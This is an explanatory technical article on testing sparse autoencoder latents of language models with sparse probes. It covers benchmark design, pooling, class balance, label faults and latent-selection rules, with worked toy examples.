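# Testing sparse autoencoder features with sparse probes when classes are balanced, unbalanced or scarce

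## What sparse autoencoders are and why they are tested with probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could name, such as French text, legal terminology or the Golden Gate Bridge. Sparse probing tests this. A researcher collects examples with and without a concept, trains a simple classifier on only a handful of the SAE's units, and measures how well it separates the two groups.

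### Activations, and the trouble with single neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a vector of numbers called activations. SAE researchers often work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token.

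In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found some neurons that come close to tracking a single concept and many that do not. One neuron in a model with 70 million parameters responded to the phrase "prime factors", the fragment "International Coven" and many other unrelated strings. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions can give them overlapping directions, causing some interference between them. Each neuron then takes part in representing many features, so its activity alone means little.

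Researchers disagree about how bad neurons are as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the neurons of a model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a description as SAEs do. Still, SAEs were built to solve the problem of superposition, which explains their design.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries into a longer vector $z$ with $n$ entries, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out, the two steps are

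$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. A latent fires on an input when its entry is above zero, and its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

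$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so any firing increases the loss. The loss uses no labels, so the SAE is trained only on activations.

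A toy example shows the trade-off between the two terms. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three latents with directions 120 degrees apart, $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The encoder uses the same directions, with $b_{\mathrm{enc}} = -0.5$ for each latent and $b_{\mathrm{pre}} = 0$. For the activation $x = (3, 0.4)$, the latents have raw values 2.5, −1.65 and −2.35, which ReLU turns into $z = (2.5, 0, 0)$. Only the first latent fires, and the decoder returns $\hat{x} = (2.5, 0)$. The reconstruction error is $0.5^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.41$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty is 1.25, so the loss is 1.66.

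The SAE could have reconstructed $x$ perfectly by activating two latents, at about 3.23 and 0.46. At $\lambda = 0.5$, this exact answer has no reconstruction error but a penalty of 1.85, so its total loss is higher than that of the less accurate one-latent answer. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact answer has the lower loss, 0.37 against 0.66. The value of $\lambda$ therefore determines how much accuracy the SAE gives up to represent an input with fewer latents.

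The width of an SAE, $n$, is the number of latents in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one input. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built a suite of SAEs for *SAEBench* with widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, although earlier work had found the most interpretable latents at L0 values between 20 and 200. At a width of 65,000 and an L0 of 100, about one latent in 650 fires on a given token. Gao and colleagues trained a much wider SAE, with 16 million latents, on activations from GPT-4.

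The penalty in the loss has a known side effect, which is that it shrinks the latents that do fire. Gao and colleagues therefore dropped it and used an activation function called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. L0 is then a setting that the researcher picks, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Other designs, such as JumpReLU, give each latent a learned threshold below which it stays silent. (The letter $k$ does double duty in this literature. In a TopK SAE it counts the latents that may fire; in a $k$-sparse probe, below, it counts the latents that the classifier may use.)

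### Why an SAE is hard to grade

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, explains that SAEs are harder to evaluate than most machine learning systems because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model truly uses, so there is nothing to check the dictionary against. For a long time, researchers relied on the two quantities in the loss, reconstruction error and sparsity, and considered an SAE better if it reconstructed activations more accurately at the same L0.

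Reconstruction and sparsity are weak substitutes for a direct test of whether an SAE has found meaningful features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping one direction for each possible input, and would teach its user nothing. Good reconstruction can also be misleading at ordinary sizes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them with exactly the right width and L0. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some directions are far more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and TopK, the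 best, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were frequent ones.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a related mismatch on a larger artificial model with 16,384 known features. Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that smaller subsets of the dictionary can also reconstruct the input on their own, matched the true features best but were poor at reconstruction. Researchers can check this on artificial data because they know the true features, but the results don't show whether an SAE has found what is inside Gemma or GPT-4. For real models, they need outside evidence about what the latents mean, and human labels are an obvious source.

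### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. The usual choice is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$:

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it does not. A dense probe may put weight on every dimension of $x$, which for Gemma-2-2B means 2,304 weights and a constant. It is a strong, standard baseline. If a dense probe can pick out French text, then a weighted sum of the activations contains information about whether a text is French. But the probe reveals little about how the model arranges that information, because its weights may be spread over all the dimensions.

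A $k$-sparse probe uses at most $k$ units, which can be neurons or SAE latents, and gives all others a weight of zero. With $k = 1$ and SAE latents, the classifier consists of one latent, one weight and one constant. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this limited capacity is an advantage because the probe cannot memorise patterns that happen to go with the label or build its own version of the concept. If the probe succeeds, the units it uses already represented most of the concept.

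### From neurons to SAE latents

Sparse probes were used on neurons before they were used on SAEs. In May 2023 Gurnee and colleagues used them to look for neurons that respond to particular features in seven Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 features, from parts of speech and programming languages to the occupations of famous people. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed to specialise, including one for French and one for the programming language Go. To test whether the French neuron mattered, they fixed it at zero. Prediction loss on French text rose by 8% on average in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, where a single neuron is a far smaller part of the whole. In the early layers, they could isolate features such as the compound "social security" cleanly only by adding up several neurons, each of which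 also fired on unrelated text.

They cautioned that a probe's success doesn't establish exactly what a neuron represents. Neurons that looked like detectors for the names of certain athletes turned out to respond to words about the sport in general when more text was examined. Features can also be compositions. A model might represent "living female soccer player" through separate neurons for living, female and soccer. A one-neuron probe would then do badly and a three-neuron probe well, even though nothing was wrong with the model or the probe.

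In June 2024 Gao and colleagues turned the idea into a score for SAEs. They assembled 61 yes/no classification tasks, among them the language of a text, the topic of a news story and the occupation of a person. For each task they fitted a one-latent logistic probe to every latent in the SAE, and kept the best result:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log\big(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\big)\big]$$

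The quantity inside is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when the probe gives a low probability to the true label, so lower is better. Here $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before the activation function either sets it to zero or leaves it unchanged. Taking the minimum over $i$ makes this a test of the whole SAE rather than of a particular latent, because the score depends on how well the best latent in the dictionary matches the concept. Scoring the 16-million-latent SAE takes roughly a billion tiny probes.

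On the SAEs for GPT-4, the score improved during training, although the training used no labels, and it beat a baseline that used individual entries of the residual stream. The authors wrote that "our probe based metric is quite noisy" and thought that more and better tasks would help. They also acknowledged that the metric rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural, since people chose all 61 tasks. The raw losses are also hard to interpret. A probe that ignores the text and always predicts the overall share of positives has a cross-entropy of 0.69 when half the examples are positive and 0.20 when 5% are, so the loss can be low on a task with few positives even if the latent is uninformative.

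Later benchmarks keep the core of this design. The most relevant here are the sparse probing test in SAEBench, which uses five datasets, and sae-probes, which uses 113.

### What a good score is supposed to show

An SAE is trained without labels for concepts such as French, sentiment or politicians. If one of its latents predicts such a label well on new examples, the SAE has separated that concept from the rest of the activation on its own. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. On this view, sparse probing is a search for the probe in the set that matches a given label. If predicting the label takes two or five latents, the SAE has split the concept among them. If no small group works, the SAE may have missed the concept, spread it over many latents, or divided the activations in ways that don't match the label.

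Because sparse probing searches the whole dictionary, a wider dictionary makes it more likely that some latent fits the label by luck or through a correlated property. Korznikov and colleagues raise this objection, and they found that SAEs with random, frozen parts do almost as well on sparse probing as fully trained ones. A good score is therefore better evidence when it is compared with scores from random directions or single neurons, for example.

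It is also easy to run together two questions that need different comparisons:

- Does the SAE contain the concept? The evidence is how well one latent or a few can do, and how much better they do than other small sets of units.
- Is an SAE probe a better classifier than a dense probe? The evidence is a contest on held-out examples, where the SAE probe may use as many latents as help it.

An SAE can have a latent that captures a concept and still be worse than a dense probe at detecting it. Suppose one latent classifies 88% of texts correctly and a dense probe 95%. The latent may be very useful to someone who wants to read the model's internals, but the dense probe is the better detector. Conversely, a probe on 128 latents can match the dense probe even though none of the 128 represents anything close to the concept.

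There is reason to expect the dense probe to perform better. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this to explain why SAEs perform disappointingly at detecting concepts that a researcher names in advance. They think the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which a probing task does not measure because it starts with a known concept.

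In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a sensible hypothesis for why SAE probes might perform better. If the latents already correspond to concepts, a classifier that starts from them has less to learn, which should help most where learning is hard.

### Balance and scarcity

Two such hard conditions are unbalanced classes and scarce data. The class ratio is $n_1/n$, where $n_1$ is the number of positive examples, meaning those with the concept, and $n$ is the total. A task is balanced when this ratio is one half and unbalanced otherwise. Researchers usually balance a task by discarding surplus negatives. Data are scarce when there are few labelled examples to learn from, whatever the ratio. The two conditions often occur together. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which extends sparse probing to vision models, treats each of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet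 as a separate task. It uses 50 training images per class to choose the units and keeps every available image of the other classes as a negative in the evaluation, so about one image in a thousand is positive.

The class ratio matters because a probe can score well on a convenient sample even when most of what activates it in ordinary text is something else. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 (the maximum is 1) for the titles of scientific papers, but titles made up less than half of its firings, and the rest were section headings. Scarcity matters because nobody can reliably fit 2,304 weights to 20 examples, so a probe that chooses from a few ready-made concepts has, in principle, its best chance when examples are scarce.

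## How the concept tasks are built

Each probing task converts a set of texts with yes/no labels into a table with one row per text, one column per latent and a final column for the label. The probe uses only this table. Choices such as which texts serve as negatives and which tokens to include can change the score substantially, even with the same SAE.

### From an article to a row of numbers

AG News is a public collection of news articles sorted by subject, and both SAEBench and sae-probes draw tasks from it. Suppose the concept is "this article is about sport". The researcher labels sports articles 1 and all others 0, runs the language model on every article, and saves the residual stream at one layer. A 60-token article yields 60 activation vectors. The SAE's encoder turns each vector into a row of latent values. With 16,000 latents and an L0 of 100, the article becomes a grid of 960,000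 numbers, of which about 6,000 are above zero. A pooling step reduces the 60 rows to one, which goes into the table.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations of a particular layer, so choosing a layer also means choosing an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on middle layers, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Kantamneni and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They fitted ordinary probes to raw activations at several layers, found that layer 20 gave the best results, and then ran all 113 tasks on that layer.

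A reader objected to this in a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study. A model may represent a concept with a few directions at some other layer but not at layer 20. A dense probe can still combine many weakly related dimensions at layer 20, while a k-sparse probe is limited to k inputs. This is a fair objection to comparing SAE probes with dense probes, but it matters less for comparing two SAEs at the same layer.

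### Last token, mean or maximum

Three ways of pooling are common. The table below applies them to three latents with invented values on the text "The Celtics won again."

| Latent for | The | Celtics | won | again | . | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball teams | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 8 |
| sports reporting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| full stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 5 |

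In Gemma, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues probe the last token for this reason, and because most probing studies do. In the example, the basketball latent is inactive on the last token, and the full-stop latent is the most active.

Averaging each latent's activations over a text keeps some signal from every latent that fires, but dilutes those that fire only once. In a text of 128 tokens, a single activation of 8 gives a mean of 0.06. The maximum stays at 8, but a longer text has more tokens on which a latent can misfire, so the maximum tends to rise with length.

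Karvonen and colleagues tried both the mean and the maximum of the latent values across tokens, and kept the mean because it gave slightly higher accuracy. They encode each token before averaging, since an average of many activations would be unlike the inputs the encoder was trained on. They leave out padding and the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text because some SAEs weren't trained on them. One example is Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

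Taking the maximum over tokens suits SAE latents, for which zero means absent. Zero has no such meaning for the raw dimensions of an activation, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum of each raw dimension works poorly. A dense probe therefore needs a different way to use all the tokens. Most of the advantage that pooling gave SAE probes disappeared once dense probes could also use all the tokens.

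### SAEBench's 35 tasks

SAEBench draws on five sources: biographies labelled by profession, Amazon reviews labelled by product category and by sentiment, proceedings of the European Parliament in several languages, source code from GitHub, and AG News. Each class becomes a one-versus-rest task, such as Python files against files in the other chosen languages. Karvonen and colleagues sample 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples per task and cut every text to 128 tokens. They also drop the first 150 characters of each GitHub file, about 50 tokens, in what they call a crude attempt to remove licence notices that could reveal the language.

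SAEBench has 35 tasks, but papers describe its size in different ways. Chanin compares SAEBench's 5 datasets with the 113 in sae-probes, although the 5 are sources and the 113 are tasks. Counted the same way, SAEBench has 35 tasks from 5 sources, and sae-probes has 113 tasks from the 27 sources that Kantamneni and colleagues credit in their list. Karvonen and colleagues limit each subset to five classes, so five datasets with one subset each could supply at most 25 tasks. Some datasets must therefore supply several subsets, and counting each subset as a dataset gives a number above five.

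The subsets are there to control the class ratio. The examples that count towards the score are probably close to half positive, unless the fitting step gives extra weight to the rarer class. Karvonen and colleagues accept a share of positives as low as 0.2, which is each class's share when five classes are equally common. At that share, a probe that always predicted "no" would be right 80% of the time, and a fitted probe should rarely do worse. But Karvonen and colleagues report a score of only 0.65 for probes on individual entries of the residual stream, and Chanin measured an average accuracy of 0.72 for one-latent probes on a standard Gemma SAE.

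### The 113 tasks of sae-probes

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues explain that they wanted tasks that would be hard for probes, to avoid street-lighting, which means looking only where it is easy to look. One task is to tell whether a news headline ran on the front page. Another is to tell whether the first half of a prompt logically entails the second. Others cover spam, hate speech, the type of cancer in a medical text, and the New York borough where a named place is located.

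Many of the tasks are related, so the suite contains fewer independent tests than tasks. Thirty come from the earlier neuron study by Gurnee and colleagues, and 21 of those ask whether a text contains a particular phrase, such as "living room" or "blood pressure". An SAE that is good at detecting fixed phrases therefore has an advantage on nearly a fifth of the suite. Many of the remaining tasks come in groups of three from a single source, such as those for Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx.

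Prompts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens. The researchers cut longer texts from the beginning to keep the last token, which the probe uses. Every test set has at least 100 examples, and the average is 1,945. Results on smaller test sets are noisier. A probe with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points on 100 examples and 0.9 points on 1,945. The researchers score probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

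The software package that carries the tasks, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, has three settings, and the original study defines them:

- **Normal:** 1,024 training examples, or as many as the dataset has, with balanced classes.
- **Scarcity:** 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with the standard test set.
- **Imbalance:** 19 shares of positives from 0.05 to 0.95, with the same share in the test set as in training.

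The study also covered flipped training labels and test texts that differ in kind from the training texts, but the package offers neither as a setting. Its documentation recommends the normal setting for standard benchmarking. That setting uses balanced classes and plentiful data, so its score doesn't measure performance on rare concepts or small samples.

SAEBench has since added the suite. The current package, *SAE Bench*, lists "Sparse Probing" and "Sparse Probing (SAE Probes version)" as separate evaluations. The two differ in almost every choice described so far, so a sparse probing score from SAEBench is ambiguous unless the version is given.

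| | SAEBench's original test | sae-probes, normal setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35 | 113 |
| Credited sources | 5 | 27 |
| Text length | cut to 128 tokens | 5 to 1,024 tokens |
| Pooling | mean over tokens | last token |
| Training examples | 4,000 | up to 1,024 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | at least 100, on average 1,945 |
| Positives | at least a fifth in each class subset | half |

### What balancing gains and loses

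When the classes are balanced, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 and a cross-entropy of 0.693 on every task. Researchers can then average scores across the French, spam and thyroid cancer tasks without one task having a much easier baseline than another.

In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained SAEs that share one set of 8,192 latents across several vision and text models, then tested single latents on Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs. Of its 601 yes/no labels, they kept the 432 with at least 50 positive photographs. They scored each label by the loss of its best single latent, as Gao and colleagues had done for text. Lower is better, and guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Their SAEs averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, depending on the variant and the model, compared with 0.64 to 0.65 for an older method.

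Balancing reduces the amount of data in a task, especially for rare concepts. A label with 50 positives leaves a task of only 100 photographs, which makes a good fit by chance more likely. For the artificial tasks in his audit, Chanin draws a pool of 60,000 activations and takes up to 512 positives and 512 negatives for training, and up to 1,500 of each for testing. A feature that fires on 1% of activations has only 600 positives in that pool, fewer than the 2,012 a full task would use.

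Balancing the classes also removes the concept's natural frequency and most of the evidence about false alarms. Suppose 1% of 100,000 texts are about basketball. A balanced task keeps the 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives and discards the other 98,000 texts. If one negative in 500 is about volleyball, the task contains about two volleyball texts, too few to affect the score. A latent that fires on any ball sport could look almost perfect. On the full collection, it would flag about 200 volleyball texts alongside the 1,000 basketball texts it should find.

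### The choice of negatives sets the difficulty

A latent that fires on 99% of source code in any language and on 1% of ordinary prose would detect Python with 99% accuracy on a balanced task whose negatives are random prose. If the negatives were C and Java files instead, its accuracy would fall to about 50%, because it would fire on nearly every example.

Negative examples are easier to tell apart from positive ones when they are random text than when they are near misses. One-versus-rest tasks tend to use near misses, since the negatives come from the same source as the positives and differ mainly in the property of interest. In the sae-probes task on basketball players, "Jimmy Butler" is a positive example and "Steve Balboni", a baseball player, is a negative one, so a latent for athletes' names in general would not help distinguish them.

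A one-versus-rest design also ties the class ratio to the choice of negatives. If every language has the same number of examples, a task that separates Python from C is half positive. Adding Java, PHP and HTML to the negatives lowers the share of positives to a fifth, but three quarters of the negatives are then new, and HTML is less like Python than C is. If the score changes, it is unclear how much is due to the ratio and how much to the new negatives.

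The imbalance setting in sae-probes avoids most of this problem because it varies the share of positives within a single dataset and keeps the negatives the same kind of text. It doesn't test what usually happens when a detector moves from a benchmark to ordinary text, where positives become rarer and negatives more varied at the same time. To learn how a latent will behave on ordinary text, a researcher needs negatives from that text, including near misses, at roughly the frequency at which they occur.

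### Faults in the labels

Open Images has incomplete annotations, as Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues acknowledge, so some photographs used as negatives will contain the object. Kantamneni and colleagues found more serious labeling problems among the 113 text tasks by looking at which single latent did best on each.

One task uses CoLA, a set of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text reached an AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences where it contradicted the label looked plainly ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels grammatical. The researchers then had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority vote differed from the CoLA label on 25% of them.

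The true error rate is probably lower. When CoLA's creators checked the labels against native speakers, they found 13% disagreement. The three models also rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but acceptable. Still, errors on this scale limit what a score can show. If a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong, a flawless grammar detector would flag 75% of one class and 25% of the other, for an AUC of 0.75. A probe could beat it only by learning the errors. The larger probes seem to have done something like this. On sentences where the vote and the label differed, the single latent matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and a dense probe matched it least often.

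The task of telling human text from ChatGPT's has a different fault, because the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The best latent had an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Last-token pooling makes this worse, since it uses only the final position, where this incidental difference occurs. The dense probe for this task also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

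Other tasks have similar shortcuts. A latent for questions that begin with "Why" picks out questions about causes with an AUC of 0.95, which may be a reasonable way to identify them, while a latent for strings of numbers picks out headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78. These interpretations rely on descriptions that a language model wrote for each latent, and the descriptions can be wrong. For example, a latent that picks out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99 is described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

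One latent reached an AUC of 0.99 on each of the three AG News tasks and 1.00 on a task of identifying short texts. Its description mentions mathematical and programming notation, but Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it tracks text length and classed the results as spurious.

The three scores also imply that at least one of the tasks takes its negatives from outside the other AG News articles, or processes them differently. A one-latent probe ranks texts on a single scale. If the negatives for each topic were the other AG News articles, one topic could sit at the top of that scale and another at the bottom, but the third would be in the middle and could not reach 0.99. A simple way to catch such faults is to fit a probe to each text's length or final character and see how much of the score remains to be explained.

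## How latents are chosen and the probe is fitted

A sparse probe uses only a few latents, so a researcher must first choose them. SAEBench and sae-probes both choose the latents whose average value differs most between positive and negative examples. This rule takes little compute, but it favours latents with large values and becomes noisier as positives become rare.

### The standard procedure

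1. Encode every example with the SAE and pool over tokens, so that each example has one value per latent.
2. For each latent, compute the mean value on the training positives and on the training negatives, and take the absolute difference.
3. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights to those $k$ columns.
5. Score the fitted probe on held-out examples.

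Write $Z_{ji}$ for the value of latent $i$ on example $j$, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ for the sets of training positives and negatives, of sizes $n_1$ and $n_0$. The quantity in step 2 is

$$d_i = \left|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{j\in T_1} Z_{ji} - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j\in T_0} Z_{ji}\right|$$

The absolute value matters because a latent that fires mostly on negatives is as useful as one that fires mostly on positives. For example, in the sae-probes task on whether a historical figure is male, the best single latent that Kantamneni and colleagues found responds to references to women and has an AUC of 0.89.

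Step 2 has to use training examples only. Otherwise a latent that matched the test labels by luck would earn a good score.

Step 4 finds the weights $w$ and the intercept $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy, summed over the training examples, plus a penalty of $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$. This L1 penalty can push a weight to exactly zero, so a probe with $k$ latents may end up using fewer. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten penalty strengths spanning ten orders of magnitude. With more than 128 examples, they train on 80% and keep the strength that gives the best AUC on the other 20%; with fewer, they use other splits. According to Chanin, this tuning makes sae-probes less sensitive than SAEBench's original test to how the probe is trained.

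### A worked example

Suppose the concept is "this text is about basketball", the training set has eight texts, and the SAE has four latents. All the values are invented.

| Text | Basketball teams | Sports reporting | Numerals | Free throws | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
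| 6 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of positives | 5 | 4 | 25 | 1 | |
| Mean of negatives | 0 | 2 | 19 | 0 | |
| Difference | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | |

With $k = 1$ the rule picks the numerals latent, which fires on every text and only somewhat more strongly on basketball texts. With $k = 2$ it adds the basketball teams latent. Fitting the two-latent probe with $\lambda = 1$ gives weights of 0.56 for basketball teams and 0.11 for numerals, and an intercept of −3.45. Without the penalty, the basketball teams weight would grow without limit, because that latent fires only on positives and a larger weight always reduces the loss.

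The example also has four held-out texts. Two are about basketball, with values of (7, 18) and (0, 24) for the basketball and numerals latents, and two are not, with values of (0, 29) and (0, 15). The probe gives them probabilities of 0.92, 0.31, 0.44 and 0.14, in that order. At a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies three of the four texts correctly. It also ranks three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. A probe on the numerals latent alone would have had an AUC of 0.5 on these texts, although its AUC on the training texts was 0.84.

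### Large values beat clean ones

A latent's mean on a class is the share of the class's examples it fires on multiplied by its average value when it fires. A latent that fires on one positive in ten with a value of 5, and never on a negative, has a mean difference of 0.5 between the classes. A latent that fires on every example, with a mean of 40 on positives and 39 on negatives, has a difference of 1 and ranks higher, even if its values vary so much that the two classes overlap almost completely.

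The selected latents can be a mixed group. For the sae-probes task whose concept is the phrase "living room", Kantamneni and colleagues listed the eight latents with the largest mean differences. One, described as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlours, separated the classes perfectly on validation data. The other seven included latents described as numbers and dates, technical terms from computing and engineering, and laboratory equipment, with AUCs of 0.75, 0.92 and 0.73 respectively. The descriptions may be wrong, but a probe on all eight clearly isn't a pure living-room detector.

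Dividing the mean difference by the spread of the latent's values within each class reduces the advantage of latents with large values. In the toy example, this ranks the basketball latent first.

### Other ways to choose

The table below gives the four toy latents' scores under several selection rules.

| Latent | Mean difference | Difference ÷ spread | Difference in firing rate | Mutual information (bits) | One-latent AUC |
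|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball teams | 5 | 2.04 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Sports reporting | 2 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Numerals | 6 | 1.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Free throws | 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

**Mutual information** measures how much knowing whether a latent fired reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I = \sum_{f,y} p(f,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(f,y)}{p(f)\,p(y)}$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if not. This version favours latents that are silent on one class, even if their values on the other are small. It also ignores useful differences in how strongly a latent fires, so the numerals latent scores zero.

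**One probe per latent** is the most direct rule for $k = 1$. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of single neurons in models of tabular data, fits a separate one-unit logistic regression to every neuron and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. This is guaranteed to find the neuron that best fits the training data, and scale matters little because each probe sets its own weight. Gao and colleagues do the same for SAE latents, which requires the billion small probes described earlier. Kantamneni and colleagues use less computation when they look for each task's best latent. They shortlist 128 latents by mean difference and fit a one-latent probe to each, so they can miss a clean latent whose values are too small to make the shortlist.

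**Binarised latents** replace each value with 1 if it is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this because Gallifant and colleagues had reported that it helped. They took the maximum over tokens, set the threshold at 1 as in the earlier study, and found that binarising made the probes worse. An ordinary one-latent probe fits its own threshold to the task, at the value $-b/w$ where its probability crosses one half. For this reason, Chanin notes, sparse probing doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often, as long as its values are higher when the concept is present. Binarising at a fixed threshold prevents the probe from fitting the threshold to the task.

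A researcher can also rank the units by their **L1 weights**, fitting one L1-penalised probe to all of them and keeping those with the largest weights. This rule can account for overlap, since two latents that carry the same information need not both get a large weight, whereas the mean-difference rule scores each latent alone and may pick both. If the penalty is strong enough, every weight is zero, and as the researcher relaxes it, the first latent to get a nonzero weight is always the one with the largest mean difference. This is because, when every weight is zero, the gradient of the total loss for each weight has size exactly $n_1 n_0/n$ times the latent's mean difference. In the toy example, these sizes are 12 for numerals and 10 for basketball teams. Large values therefore give a latent an advantage here too, unless the researcher rescales the columns first.

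None of these rules is certain to find the best group of $k$ latents. With 16,384 latents, there are about $10^{19}$ possible groups of five. Gurnee and colleagues adapted an optimisation method that can prove it has found the best group when $k$ is small. For larger $k$, they used adaptive thresholding, repeatedly refitting the probe and dropping the units with the smallest weights. To reduce the computation both methods needed, they first selected a subset of units by mean difference, so the proof of optimality covers only groups drawn from that subset.

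Karvonen and colleagues chose plain mean difference for SAEBench because Gurnee and colleagues had found that it performed about as well as more complex methods. But Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on neurons, which are active on most inputs. It's less clear that the result carries over to SAE latents, which are usually zero and differ greatly in how often and how strongly they fire.

Researchers who trace a model's computations often rank latents by ablation instead, measuring how much the model's prediction loss rises when they set a latent to zero. This ranking uses no labels, so it cannot replace the rules above, and it can be unstable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked latents this way in ten models. In five of them, an average of at least 43 of the top 50 latents had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start.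 This happened because each SAE reconstructed a few extremely large activation values from a different set of latents. The two Gemma 2 models did not have this problem, and 87% and 92% of their top latents recurred.

### How many latents, and from which SAE

The right number of latents, $k$, depends on the question. A one-latent probe tests whether the SAE has a single latent for the concept. Karvonen and colleagues report results for $k$ of 1, 2 and 5 but base their analysis on 1. A low score at $k = 1$ doesn't always mean the SAE is bad, since the model may build a concept such as "living female soccer player" from several features.

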